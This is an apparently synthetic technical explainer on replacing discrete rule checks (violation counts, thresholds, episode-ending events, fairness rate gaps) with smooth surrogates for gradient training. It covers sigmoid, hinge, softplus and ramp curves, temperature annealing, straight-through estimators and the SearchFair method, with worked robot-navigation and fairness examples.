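# Differentiable relaxations of discrete rule violations for gradient-based training

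## Why a rule that counts violations gives no gradient

Engineers train delivery robots, driving software and language models by adjusting large sets of numbers in small steps, each of which should lower a measured error. But many of the rules these systems must obey give only a yes, a no or a whole number. For example, a rule may count how often a robot came too close to a person, check whether a speed is over a limit, or record whether a collision happened. A small change in behaviour usually leaves the result unchanged. During training, engineers therefore replace the check with a *differentiable relaxation*, or surrogate, which is a smooth function that gives a slightly safer path a slightly better score. The check itself, called the *original rule*, still decides whether the system complied.

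A *policy* is the function that turns an agent's current situation into its next action. It is usually a neural network, and its adjustable numbers are its parameters, θ. Running the policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that follows. A *loss* L is a number computed from the behaviour that is lower when the behaviour is better. Reinforcement learning work mostly maximises a reward, which is a loss with the sign flipped. The *gradient* of the loss, ∇L, is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. *Gradient descent* repeatedly moves every parameter a little way against its slope, θ ← θ − η∇L, where η is a small step size.

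Measuring those slopes by trial would take far too much computation. Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* that nudging each parameter up and down and rerunning the program takes two runs per parameter. A network with a million parameters would need two million runs for one step. *Backpropagation* gets all the slopes from one forward run and one backward pass. It splits the program into elementary operations with known derivatives, then works back from the loss to the parameters, multiplying the derivatives according to the chain rule.

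If the simulator is a differentiable program, the backward pass can continue through the physics. In *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*, Aroosh and Taitler (2026) show that an action affects a later reward through the product of the sensitivities of all the states in between. Discrete rules cause trouble here because a single factor of zero between the parameters and the loss eliminates any gradient that would have passed through it.

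### A robot passes a person

Suppose a robot drives past someone, and a sensor records the distance between them at five moments: 2.0, 1.3, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.6 m. The rule requires at least 1.2 m, the outer edge of the "personal zone" (0.45 to 1.2 m) in the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of proxemics. Roboticists still use Hall's theory. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, scores a robot by the percentage of time it spends in each of his zones.

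The *violation margin* z measures how far the behaviour breaks the rule. It is positive for a violation and zero or negative for compliance. Here z = 1.2 − d, where d is the distance in metres. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention for a driving planner, with the margin defined as required clearance minus actual clearance for collisions and predicted speed minus permitted speed for speeding. The *indicator function* 1{z > 0} equals 1 when z > 0 and 0 otherwise. Adding up the indicators gives the number of violations.

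| Moment | Distance d (m) | Margin z (m) | 1{z > 0} | max(0, z) (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2 | 0.3 |

The count is 2. If the path shifts away from the person so that every distance grows by the same amount s, a shift of 1 cm changes the two offending distances to 1.01 and 1.11 m, and the count is still 2. With a shift of 10 cm, they become 1.10 and 1.20 m, and the count drops to 1 because the second distance now just meets the rule. At 20 cm, the count reaches 0. Plotted against s, the count is a step function that drops exactly at the five margins in the table and is flat everywhere else.

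Gradient descent uses the slope at the current position, and at s = 0 that slope is zero, just as it would be for a path with no violations. Measuring the slope with a larger nudge doesn't help, because the result reflects only the size of the nudge. A 10 cm nudge gives a slope of −10 violations per metre, and a 9 cm nudge gives 0.

A heavier penalty does not help either, because multiplying a zero gradient by a thousand still gives zero. Adding the count to a loss with other terms raises the reported loss but leaves every parameter update unchanged. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) gives a small counterexample with the same problem, built from standard machine-learning parts. A constraint caps a model's mean squared error at 0.25 on a subgroup of 15 positive and 5 negative examples. Over a whole region of parameter values, the training algorithm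 gets a noisy signal that the model is breaking the constraint, but the gradient is completely flat, whatever weight the algorithm puts on the constraint. The flatness there comes from the model, not from a counting rule, but the example still shows that information about how bad a violation is does not include which direction would reduce it.

### Thresholds, counts and events

A *threshold rule* loses its gradient at the comparison. The indicator is constant on either side of z = 0, so its derivative is zero there, and it has no derivative at z = 0, where it jumps. The zero derivative is the main problem, because a path almost never lands on exactly 1.2 m. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) likewise notes that comparison operators have a derivative almost everywhere, but that it is "uninformative" because it is zero.

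Automatic differentiation, the general technique behind backpropagation, also computes a gradient of zero for a violation count. Suppose a program adds 1 to the count if d is below 1.2 and adds 0 otherwise. As Quera-Bofarull and colleagues describe, automatic differentiation records only the branch that ran. Both branches add constants, which have slope zero, and the record omits the comparison that used d to choose between them. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) lists thresholding, Boolean logic, indexing and sorting among the operations that return zero or undefined gradients in JAX and PyTorch, two standard libraries for automatic differentiation.

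Thresholds in a simulation flatten the loss in the same way. Aroosh and Taitler plot the total reward for two power generators, each running at a constant output, in a model with activation costs and feasibility conditions. The surface consists of large flat regions with abrupt transitions between them. An optimiser that starts inside a flat region has no gradient to follow.

Counts and rates are built from indicators, which have zero slope almost everywhere, so counts and rates do too. Peng, Travadi and colleagues (2025) work through this for classifiers in *Exact Reformulation and Optimization for Direct Metric Optimization in Binary Imbalanced Classification*. Recall is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Both are ratios of counts, so both have zero gradient almost everywhere.

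Averaging over more cases makes the steps in the violation rate smaller but doesn't remove them. With five measurements, one violation more or less changes the rate by 20 percentage points. With 5,000, it changes the rate by 0.02 points, and a plot of the rate looks like a smooth curve. The rate is still constant between steps, so backpropagation still returns zero.

Researchers evaluate robots with rates of this kind. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, report "space compliance", the percentage of a robot's trajectory that falls inside a zone around the pedestrian (so lower is better, despite the name). Their robot scored 14 per cent when a model of pedestrian movement steered it and 11 per cent with a variant that also reacts to time to collision. For ORCA, a collision-avoidance algorithm, they quote 49 per cent from earlier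 work. These rates are good measurements, but as they stand, none of them could serve as a loss for backpropagation.

An *event rule* depends on whether something happened, when it happened, or what happened first. In the example, the robot first enters the 1.2 m zone at the third moment. If the path shifts 10 cm away, first entry is still at the third moment. If it shifts 11 cm closer, first entry jumps to the second moment, and if it shifts 20 cm away, the robot never enters, so there is no time of first entry. A rule about order of arrival, such as which of two cars reached a junction first, applies a threshold to the difference between two times, so its result stays fixed until the order of arrival changes.

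A collision that ends the episode can also lower the count, because later violations are never measured. If the robot had hit the person just after the third moment, there would be no fourth measurement and the count would be 1 instead of 2, so the worse run would get the better score. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) avoids this by reporting the collision rate separately and computing its proximity statistics over successful episodes only, since failed episodes are often shorter and distort the figures. This fixes the evaluation, but the count still gives no gradient.

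Even a simulator designed to be differentiable can contain rule checks that give no gradient. In *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2025) used Waymax, a driving simulator whose equations of motion pass gradients from a car's later positions back to its earlier actions. Its checks for collisions and for leaving the road return Booleans, which pass no gradients. They trained a small neural network to estimate how likely such an event was and took gradients from that estimate.

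### Jumps and kinks

Some breaks in smoothness are harmless by comparison. The function max(0, z) equals the margin z when there is a violation and 0 otherwise. It has a *kink* at z = 0, where its slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1 but its value does not jump.

The values of max(0, z) in the table add up to 0.3 m. Shifting the path by 1 cm reduces the total to 0.28 m, so the slope is −2 per metre of shift, one unit for each violating moment. The size of the slope therefore equals the violation count. The function max(0, z) is flat only where the rule holds and no correction is needed, whereas the indicator is also flat where the rule is violated, so it gives no useful gradient there.

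At z = 0, max(0, z) has no derivative, but it does have *subgradients*. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a line that touches the curve there and never rises above it, and an optimiser can use one of those slopes. Which one it gets may depend on how the function is coded. *Branch-Extended Automatic Differentiation* (Hückelheim, Larson and Menickelly, 2026) compares two equally valid ways to code the maximum of a and b. One returns a when the two are equal and the other returns b, and automatic differentiation follows whichever branch ran. Kinks can still cause problems for an optimiser. On two small test problems in the same paper, giving the optimiser the gradients of nearby branches as well as the active one either resolved its failures or substantially reduced the number of evaluations. This would not help at a jump, because the indicator's other branch is also flat and so has zero gradient.

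The kinked total also measures the combined size of the violations, while the original rule counts them. One moment 30 cm too close gives the same total as three moments 10 cm too close, but the count is one in the first case and three in the second.

### Discrete rules and discrete actions

The robot's behaviour in the example is continuous. It can pass a centimetre or half a centimetre further out, and the distances change smoothly. Only the scoring is discrete. In other problems the behaviour itself is discrete, as when a car takes the left or right lane, or a language model picks one word or another. There are no intermediate steps between these options, so even a smooth loss has no derivative with respect to the choice.

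Quera-Bofarull and colleagues met both difficulties in simulations of economies and epidemics. Some simulated agents die when their sugar runs out, which is a threshold on a continuous quantity. Others join whichever firm offers them the highest utility, which is a choice from a finite set. In the epidemic model, a random draw determines whether a susceptible person catches the disease, with a probability that depends on how many neighbours have it. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues found no smooth way to rewrite that draw.

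Relaxing a rule does not restore the gradient if the policy's choice is also discrete. Suppose a car chooses a lane and is then scored on whether it kept enough clearance. Replacing the clearance check with a smooth function makes the loss differentiable with respect to the distances. The lane is still a discrete choice, so no gradient passes through it to the policy's parameters. The probability of each option, however, usually does vary smoothly with those parameters.

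### Two ways out

One remedy is to train on a smooth curve instead of the indicator, such as the sigmoid, which rises gradually from 0 to 1 around z = 0. Backpropagation then works as usual, but training lowers the relaxed score, which does not guarantee fewer violations of the original rule.

The alternative is to keep the rule unchanged and optimize its expected value, the average over random variation in what the agent does. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, note that when the policy's actions include random noise, the expected cost is differentiable even where the cost is not. Suppose the robot's sideways position follows a bell curve around the planned path, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Moving the planned path 1 cm further from the person lowers the expected number of violations from about 1.98 to about 1.92.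 Any single run still returns a whole number, but the shift changes the probability of each violation.

Backpropagating through the individual runs would miss this slope, because each run's gradient is zero and so is their average. Sampling methods estimate the slope from the violation counts and the probabilities that the policy assigned to its actions. They don't need the rule's derivative, so they also work when the action is a discrete choice, such as a lane or a word.

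## Replacing the step in a rule with a smooth curve

The most common replacement for the indicator 1{z > 0} is the *sigmoid*, σ(z/T) = 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). It is close to 0 when the robot keeps well clear of the person, 0.5 at the limit, and close to 1 deep inside the forbidden zone. The *temperature* T sets how gradual the rise is and has the same units as the margin, here metres.

At T = 0.1 m, the robot's five margins (−0.8, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4 m) give sigmoid values of 0.00, 0.27, 0.88, 0.73 and 0.02. They sum to about 1.90, against a true count of 2. This difference of 0.10 is the *relaxation gap*. It is small partly by luck, because two opposite errors mostly cancel. The two violations fall short of 1 by a total of 0.39, while the three compliant moments, which the original rule counts as 0, add 0.29.

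The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ)/T, which is never exactly zero. Moving the whole path 1 cm away from the person lowers the relaxed count by about 0.05, while the true count stays at 2. The slope is 1.97 per metre for both the 10 cm intrusion and the near miss at 1.3 m, but only 1.05 per metre for the 20 cm intrusion. Training on a sigmoid therefore produces the largest gradients for the moments closest to the limit, and a smaller one for the worst violation.

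### Other curves

The table compares the sigmoid with four alternatives. The last column gives the total for the robot's path, with T = 0.1 m and a ramp width τ of 0.25 m.

| Replacement | Formula | Slope | Bounded? | Above the indicator? | Where the gradient vanishes | Robot total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z/T) | σ(1 − σ)/T | Yes | Only where the rule holds | Far from the limit, on both sides | 1.90 |
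| Hinge | max(0, 1 + z) | 1 if z > −1, otherwise 0 | No | Everywhere | z < −1 | 4.0 |
| Softplus | T ln(1 + e^(z/T)) | σ(z/T) | No | Not for small violations | Deep in compliance | 0.38 |
| Squared softplus | (softplus)² | 2 × softplus × σ(z/T) | No | Not for small violations | Deep in compliance | 0.06 |
| Ramp | 0 up to z = 0, then z/τ, then 1 from z = τ | 1/τ between 0 and τ | Yes | Nowhere | Everywhere outside 0 to τ | 1.2 |

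The *hinge* is the tightest convex function that lies above the indicator, as Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022) note in *SLIDE*. If its total is below 1, there can be no violations. But it also penalises some moments that obey the rule. With z in metres, the penalty begins 1 m before the limit, at a distance of 2.2 m, so all five of the robot's moments contribute. Dividing z by a smaller width starts the penalty closer to the limit and makes the slope steeper.

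*Softplus* is max(0, z) with its kink rounded off. *What Comes Next and Why* (2026), a paper on predicting events with learned rules, shows that as the temperature goes to zero, the sigmoid tends to the step and softplus tends to max(0, z). Softplus therefore measures the depth of a violation however low the temperature, and never becomes a violation count. The slope of softplus is the sigmoid, so the robot's softplus total falls by 1.90 per metre of shift.

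Squaring the softplus gives the worst violation the steepest slope. The slope is about 0.37 for the 20 cm intrusion and 0.19 for the 10 cm one, the reverse of the sigmoid's order. *SNAPO* (2026), a method for training controllers through a differentiable simulator, uses a squared smooth penalty of this kind even though smoothing moves the optimum. For example, suppose each metre closer to the person reduces the travel term of the loss by 0.1, and the penalty for an intrusion of z metres is max(0, z)². The penalty's slope, 2z, equals 0.1 at z = 0.05, so the best path under this loss intrudes by 5 cm. A heavier penalty shrinks the intrusion but never removes it, because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit.

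The *ramp* stays at 0 until the rule is broken, so compliant cases add no penalty. Kim and colleagues designed their version for fairness constraints. The ramp is not convex, which can make optimisation harder, but ordinary gradient descent worked well in their experiments. Its weakness is that it is flat above τ. With τ = 0.15 m, the 20 cm intrusion would get no gradient, just as under the indicator. Shifting the ramp left, so that it rises from −τ to 0, would put it above the indicator, but Kim and colleagues rejected this because compliant cases would then affect the constraint.

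*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) centres the ramp on the limit and rounds its corners by replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), where μ is a small positive number. In the paper, this curve often gave better results than the sigmoid.

Quera-Bofarull and colleagues also list the cumulative bell curve, which gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below a given value. Adding up five such curves with a standard deviation of 10 cm gives 1.98. This is exactly the expected number of violations when the robot's position varies normally with the same standard deviation, because smoothing the rule with this curve is the same calculation here as averaging the original rule over that variation.

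### Choosing a temperature

At T = 0.01 m the robot's relaxed count is 2.000, so the relaxation gap has practically disappeared. But the slope at the 20 cm intrusion also falls, from about 1.05 to about 0.0000002 per metre, which makes the sharper curve a much worse training signal.

A very gradual curve makes the slopes at all five moments too similar. At T = 1 m, they lie between 0.21 and 0.25 per metre, and the relaxed count is 2.26. The optimiser would then push almost as hard on the moment when the robot was 2 m away as on the worst intrusion.

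For a violation of depth z, the sigmoid's slope is greatest when T is about 0.65z, which is 13 cm for the 20 cm intrusion. This fits the suggestion from Quera-Bofarull and colleagues to match the width of the curve to the variation expected in the quantity being tested.

Sharper curves can still train well. Khatti and colleagues multiplied the input of their curves by a constant, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. They expected this might make training harder, but their algorithm still worked and the results improved. One likely reason is that they trained classifiers on whole datasets, where some examples usually lie close enough to the threshold to supply a gradient. A robot's path, by contrast, may have only a handful of relevant moments.

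### Lowering the temperature during training

*Annealing* starts training at a high temperature, where the gradient is informative, and lowers it in stages so that the final curve is close to the original rule. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) uses the schedule T(s) = T₀(T_min/T₀)^(s/S), where s is the current stage and S is the number of stages. With T₀ = 1 and T_min = 0.01, the temperature is 0.1 at the halfway point.

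Researchers have smoothed the yes-or-no splits of a decision tree, which have the same step as a threshold rule. In a test on 10,000 artificial data points in four classes, they trained a tree with sigmoid splits, then "froze" it by restoring the hard splits, and measured the accuracy of both versions.

| Temperature | Accuracy with smooth splits (%) | Accuracy with hard splits (%) |
|---|---|---|
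| Fixed at 100 | 46.90 | 27.05 |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35 | 83.10 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55 | 76.05 |
| Annealed from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70 | 80.65 |
| Annealed from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85 | 91.80 |

A tree trained at a fixed temperature of 1 performed well with smooth splits but lost about 7 points when the hard splits were restored. At 0.01 the drop was only 1.5 points, but the tree had learned less during training. Annealing from 1 to 0.01 avoided both problems, while starting at 100 led to a drop of 11 points. Moayyedi and Yang recommend starting at 1 when the inputs have been scaled to a standard range.

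Annealing cannot fix a violation that remains after the temperature has dropped. If the robot still intrudes by 20 cm when T reaches 2 cm, the slope of the curve at that point is about 0.002 per metre, and further cooling makes it even smaller. The relaxed count will then be accurate, but training will barely be able to reduce it because the slope is so small.

### The straight-through estimator

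Another technique, the *straight-through estimator*, keeps the original rule in the forward run and uses the smooth curve only for the gradient. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues write it as h(z) + h̃(z) − stop(h̃(z)), where h is the step, h̃ is the smooth curve, and "stop" tells the software to treat its argument as a constant when differentiating. The two smooth terms cancel in the forward run, leaving the exact step. In the backward pass, only the middle term contributes to the gradient.

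For a plain violation count, this changes only the reported loss. The robot's loss would be 2 instead of 1.90, but the gradient would be identical to the sigmoid's, because adding up the five terms leaves each slope unchanged. It matters when later calculations depend on the outcome, such as when the loss squares the count or the robot stops as soon as it enters the zone. In the stopping case, the simulation follows what would really happen instead of a blend of stopping and continuing.

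The drawback is *bias*, meaning that the gradient is wrong on average, no matter how many runs go into it. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) attributes the bias to the backward pass, which differentiates a different computation from the one the forward pass ran.

The straight-through gradient can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors, at positions 0 and 1 along a wall, to reach a point level with position 0.4. The loss is the squared distance along the wall from the door to that point, so it is 0.16 for door 0 and 0.36 for door 1. If the policy picks door 1 with probability p, the expected loss is 0.16 + 0.20p, and training should lower p. But the straight-through gradient with respect to p averages 2(p − 0.4), as though the robot could pass through the wall at position p. At p = 0.2 this is −0.4, so training raises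 p instead. It settles at p = 0.4, where the robot uses the worse door 40% of the time.

The bias would disappear if the cost changed linearly between the two doors. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) therefore describes the estimator as an unbiased estimate of a first-order approximation to the true gradient. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues expect the bias to be low when many similar agents average out, and high when individual choices make a simulation unfold very differently.

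In practice the estimator often works anyway. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) found it effective across several applications, with every forward run still exact. In *AAC* (2026), a study of which landmarks to store for a route planner, straight-through training reached 95.1 per cent of the score of a standard greedy algorithm. A different gradient estimator reached 96.7 per cent, and a method with a mathematical guarantee reached 99.5 per cent. Changing the estimator therefore closed only about a third of the gap between straight-through training and the guaranteed method, so the straight-through gradient was probably not the only reason for the lower score.

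When the discrete step is a random draw, temperature affects the noise in the gradient estimate as well as its bias. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues tested this on a random walk that moves up with probability p and down otherwise. The true slope of the expected position after t steps, with respect to p, is 2t. They used a version of the estimator that adds random noise to the options' log-probabilities and smooths the choice between them. At a temperature of 0.1, the average estimate was close to the true slope, but individual estimates varied widely. At 1.0, individual estimates varied little, but their average drifted further from the true slope with every step. A temperature of 0.5 kept both bias and noise small.

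### Relaxation and exploration in a power-generation task

Aroosh and Taitler's power-generation task, PowerGen, contains several such steps. A generator counts as running only if its output reaches a minimum, switching one on costs a fixed amount, and a fixed penalty applies whenever supply falls short of demand. Their relaxation has a sharpness setting w, which works like 1/T.

With a large w, the reward surface for two generators kept the flat regions and steep transitions of the original. A moderate w gave usable gradients but moved the best settings. With a small w, the surface was smooth and easy to optimize, but its peak could correspond to a poor or even infeasible plan in the original task.

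Aroosh and Taitler kept the relaxation sharp, at w = 100, and added random noise to the actions during training. The robot example shows why this can help. At T = 0.01 m, the slope at the 20 cm intrusion is almost zero. If the robot's position varies by 10 cm from run to run, about one run in thirty lands within 3 cm of the limit, where the slope is large. The average slope over all runs is about 0.57 per metre, so the gradient is usable again, though noisy because most runs contribute almost nothing. Adding noise would not produce a usable gradient for the unrelaxed rule, which has no slope to average.

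Their adaptive version sets how much noise to add at each time step. It first runs the policy without noise and measures how strongly the total reward responds to each action. It then repeats the run with more noise where the response was larger, and updates the policy from this second run. The table gives the average total reward in thousands, measured on the original, unrelaxed task over 20 training runs with different random seeds.

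| Task | No noise | Constant noise, σ = 1 | Constant noise, σ = 3 | Adaptive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerGen, 7 generators | −38.6 | −6.8 | −4.6 | 10.1 |
| PowerGen, 11 generators | −57.5 | 16.3 | 13.8 | 16.9 |
| Heating and ventilation, 10 zones | −3,268 | −1,694 | −1,556 | −1,371 |
| Heating and ventilation, 20 zones | −5,799 | −5,799 | −5,799 | −2,087 |
| Reservoirs, 15 | −684 | −250 | −248 | −247 |
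| Reservoirs, 30 | −2,220 | −1,218 | −1,116 | −816 |

Adding noise turned a loss into a gain in both PowerGen tasks. Adaptive noise mattered most in the 20-zone building, where constant noise did not help. With 11 generators or 15 reservoirs, its lead over the best constant setting was much smaller than the variation between seeds. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that does not differentiate the simulator, scored about −120 in both PowerGen tasks, but it had only 3,000 simulated runs to learn from, which is few for that type of method. Every relaxed method used w = 100, so these scores measure the benefit of noise but not how much a softer relaxation would have reduced performance.

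### Smoothing an event

An event such as "the episode has ended" affects every later moment, so smoothing it takes more than one sigmoid. The usual approach gives each moment a survival probability and multiplies these together over time. For example, if a robot's run ends when it first comes closer than 1.2 m, it might survive two moments under the original rule. With T = 0.1 m, its probabilities of surviving each moment are 1.00, 0.73, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.98. The probability that the run is still active is the running product of these, which is 1.00, 0.73, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.02. Adding these products gives a smoothed survival time of 1.86 moments. Moving the path 1 cm farther away raises this time by about 0.04, although the time of first entry under the original rule stays the same.

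Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, apply this to CartPole, a standard task in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. An episode ends when the cart's position x or the pole's angle ϑ passes a limit, and the score is the number of steps before that. They replace the end of the episode with

p_t = σ(β(x_max − |x_t|)) × σ(β(ϑ_max − |ϑ_t|)),

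where β = 20 is a sharpness setting, and add up the running products of p_t. Each push is a discrete choice, so they also use a straight-through estimator, with the full push in the forward run and a probability-weighted average force in the backward pass. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting gradient is generally biased.

Small errors compound in a product like this. In the standard version of CartPole, the pole's limit is 12 degrees, or about 0.21 radians. If that limit applies, a perfectly upright pole in the middle of the track has a survival probability of about 0.985 per step at β = 20. Over 1,000 steps, the smoothed score would be about 66, while the true score is 1,000. The gradient still points away from the limits, but it comes almost entirely from the early part of the episode.

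Some events also change what happens next, as when a robot stops after contact. Quera-Bofarull and colleagues smooth such a branch by mixing its two possible outcomes, v₁ and v₀, as s·v₁ + (1 − s)·v₀, where s is the smoothed condition. The program has to compute both branches every time, and the number of combinations grows quickly when conditions are nested.

Averaging survival over time can also hide a failure that is certain to happen. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces a separate survival requirement at every time step with a single requirement on a weighted average that gives later steps less weight. Meeting every separate requirement guarantees a corresponding average, but the reverse is not true. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, an agent that always fails after surviving 300 steps has an average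 survival of about 95 per cent.

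## Fairness rules: relaxing differences between group rates

Fairness rules for classifiers usually compare how often two groups of people get a favourable decision. The classifier computes a score f(x) for each person and accepts everyone with a score above 0. *Demographic parity* requires the same acceptance rate in both groups. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, give the example of a college that wants a diverse student body. They measure departures from parity by the difference

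DDP = P(f(x) > 0 | group A) − P(f(x) > 0 | group B).

*Equality of opportunity* makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is positive. Under this rule, a bank may approve fewer loans in a group that repays less often, as long as people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups. Exact equality is often too strict, so the original rule usually sets a tolerance, such as |DDP| ≤ 0.05.

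On a dataset, each rate is the number of acceptances in a group divided by the group's size. Like the violation rate, it gives no gradient, and neither does the difference between the two rates.

### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Suppose each group has four people. Group A has scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1, and group B has 1, 1, 1 and −3. The classifier accepts one person in A and three in B. Changing any score by less than 1 leaves both acceptance rates unchanged.

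The simplest relaxation is linear. It replaces the indicator with the score, so the difference in acceptance rates becomes a difference in mean scores. The table compares this relaxation with the sigmoid.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate (original rule) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Mean score (linear relaxation) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean sigmoid, T = 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
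| Mean sigmoid, T = 0.2 | 0.255 | 0.745 | 0.49 |

The linear gap is already 0 because one score of 3 cancels three rejections in group A, and one score of −3 cancels three acceptances in group B. Penalizing it would therefore leave the 50-point difference in place. The sigmoid limits how much one person can contribute. The sigmoid gap is still only about a quarter of the true gap at T = 1, but it is nearly equal to the true gap at T = 0.2.

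A widely used version of the linear relaxation is the *covariance proxy*, which Zafar and colleagues proposed in 2017. It is the covariance between group membership and score, (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) f(xᵢ), where N is the number of people, sᵢ is 1 for group A and −1 for group B, s̄ is the average of sᵢ, and f(xᵢ) is the score. Yao, Zhou and colleagues show in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) that this covariance equals the difference in mean scores multiplied by a constant that depends only on the group sizes. In the example the constant is 0.5, and the covariance is also 0.

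Lohaus and colleagues proved that linear relaxations do not depend on the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every score. Adding 2 to every score in the example raises both groups' means to 2, so the relaxed gap stays at 0. But the classifier now accepts everyone in A and three-quarters of B, so the true gap is 25 points in A's favour. Adding 4 instead makes the classifier accept everyone, so the true gap disappears, while the relaxed gap is still 0.

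The hinge, max(0, 1 + f(x)), has a similar problem. Its average over a group is an upper bound on that group's acceptance rate, but the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference between the rates. With 2 added to every score, the average hinge is 3 in both groups, so the relaxed gap is 0 while the true gap is 25 percentage points. Kim and colleagues designed their ramp partly because the hinge's good properties as a prediction loss do not carry over to fairness constraints.

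In 2019, Wu, Zhang and Wu proposed a way to get valid bounds by rewriting the DDP as the share of A accepted plus the share of B rejected, minus 1. Replacing both indicators with hinges then gives a true upper bound, and a similar concave function gives a lower bound. These bounds are very loose. For a classifier that gives everyone a score of 0.5, the true gap is 0, but the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is −1, which rules out nothing. On an artificial dataset of 600 points, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both constraints unless the permitted gap was above 1.13. The true gap can never be larger than 1, so a limit that high does not restrict it.

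### Flexible models and linear relaxations

A flexible model can satisfy a linear relaxation by changing the scores of a few people. Suppose all four people in group A score −1 and everyone in group B scores 1. Raising one score in A from −1 to 7 makes the two means equal, but the gap between the groups' rates of positive scores only falls from 100 to 75 percentage points. A simple model cannot do this as easily, because changing one person's score usually changes many others.

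Lohaus and colleagues tested whether limiting the relaxed gap reduces the true gap between group rates. They used data on 1,000 people from Adult, a US census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and varied both the limit and the strength of regularisation, which penalises complex models. Tightening the limit had no effect on the true gap when regularisation was weak, and helped only when regularisation was strong enough to keep the model simple.

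An earlier theorem by Donini and colleagues bounds the true gap in terms of the linear one if scores are, on average, close enough to +1 for accepted people and −1 for rejected people. Lohaus and colleagues object that this condition is too hard to impose during training. Donini and colleagues check it after training, when they could compute the true gap directly by counting decisions.

### SearchFair

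Lohaus and colleagues proposed a method called SearchFair, which trains on a relaxation but uses the true gap to decide how much weight to give it. It trains a classifier to minimise

L(f) + λR(f) + βΩ(f),

where L is the prediction loss, R is a convex relaxation of the signed gap, Ω is the regularisation penalty, and λ and β are weights. Because R keeps its sign, raising λ does not merely bring the two rates together. It keeps pushing in the same direction until the classifier favours the other group. The search usually starts with λ = 0 and λ = 1, after checking that these give true gaps of opposite sign. It then repeatedly halves the interval, each time training a new classifier and counting its decisions. Lohaus and colleagues used ten halvings.

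This works only if the true gap changes continuously with λ. Otherwise, it could jump from favouring one group to favouring the other without passing through zero. Their continuity theorem rules out such jumps under certain conditions, the most important being that the training problem is *strongly convex*, meaning that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, m. Each λ then has exactly one best classifier, and changing λ by Δ moves it by at most √(8BΔ/m), where B bounds the size of R. A small change in the scores affects decisions only for people near the threshold, so both acceptance rates change continuously as long as the share of people exactly at the threshold is negligible.

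The theorem applies to the whole population. In a finite dataset, the gap between group rates still changes in steps, so SearchFair's classifier is fair only up to sampling error. Deep neural networks do not generally satisfy the convexity condition. A fair classifier may also be inaccurate.

The table shows the average true gap on test data over ten runs, with the linear relaxed gap in brackets. The simple model uses a linear kernel, and the flexible model uses a radial basis function kernel. The linear relaxation is the covariance proxy, and training constrained the relaxed gap to zero.

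| Dataset | No constraint, flexible model | Linear relaxation, simple model | Linear relaxation, flexible model | SearchFair, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.21 (0.52) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.20 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.02) |
| CelebA | 0.20 (0.46) | 0.21 (0.02) | 0.17 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.38) |
| Communities and Crime | 0.67 (2.64) | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.45 (0.22) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| COMPAS | 0.20 (0.39) | 0.03 (0.01) | 0.12 (0.24) | 0.07 (0.11) |
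| Dutch census | 0.16 (0.50) | 0.03 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.07) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| German Credit | 0.05 (0.16) | 0.07 (0.24) | 0.06 (0.17) | 0.05 (0.08) |

The linear relaxation fails most clearly on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether a celebrity is smiling and the groups are men and women. Both models trained on the relaxation had a relaxed gap of only 0.02 but a true gap of about 0.2. SearchFair's classifier had a relaxed gap of 0.38 but a true gap of 0.01, so the fairest of the three classifiers looked much less fair than the other two when measured by the relaxed gap. SearchFair raised the error rate from 15% to 17%.

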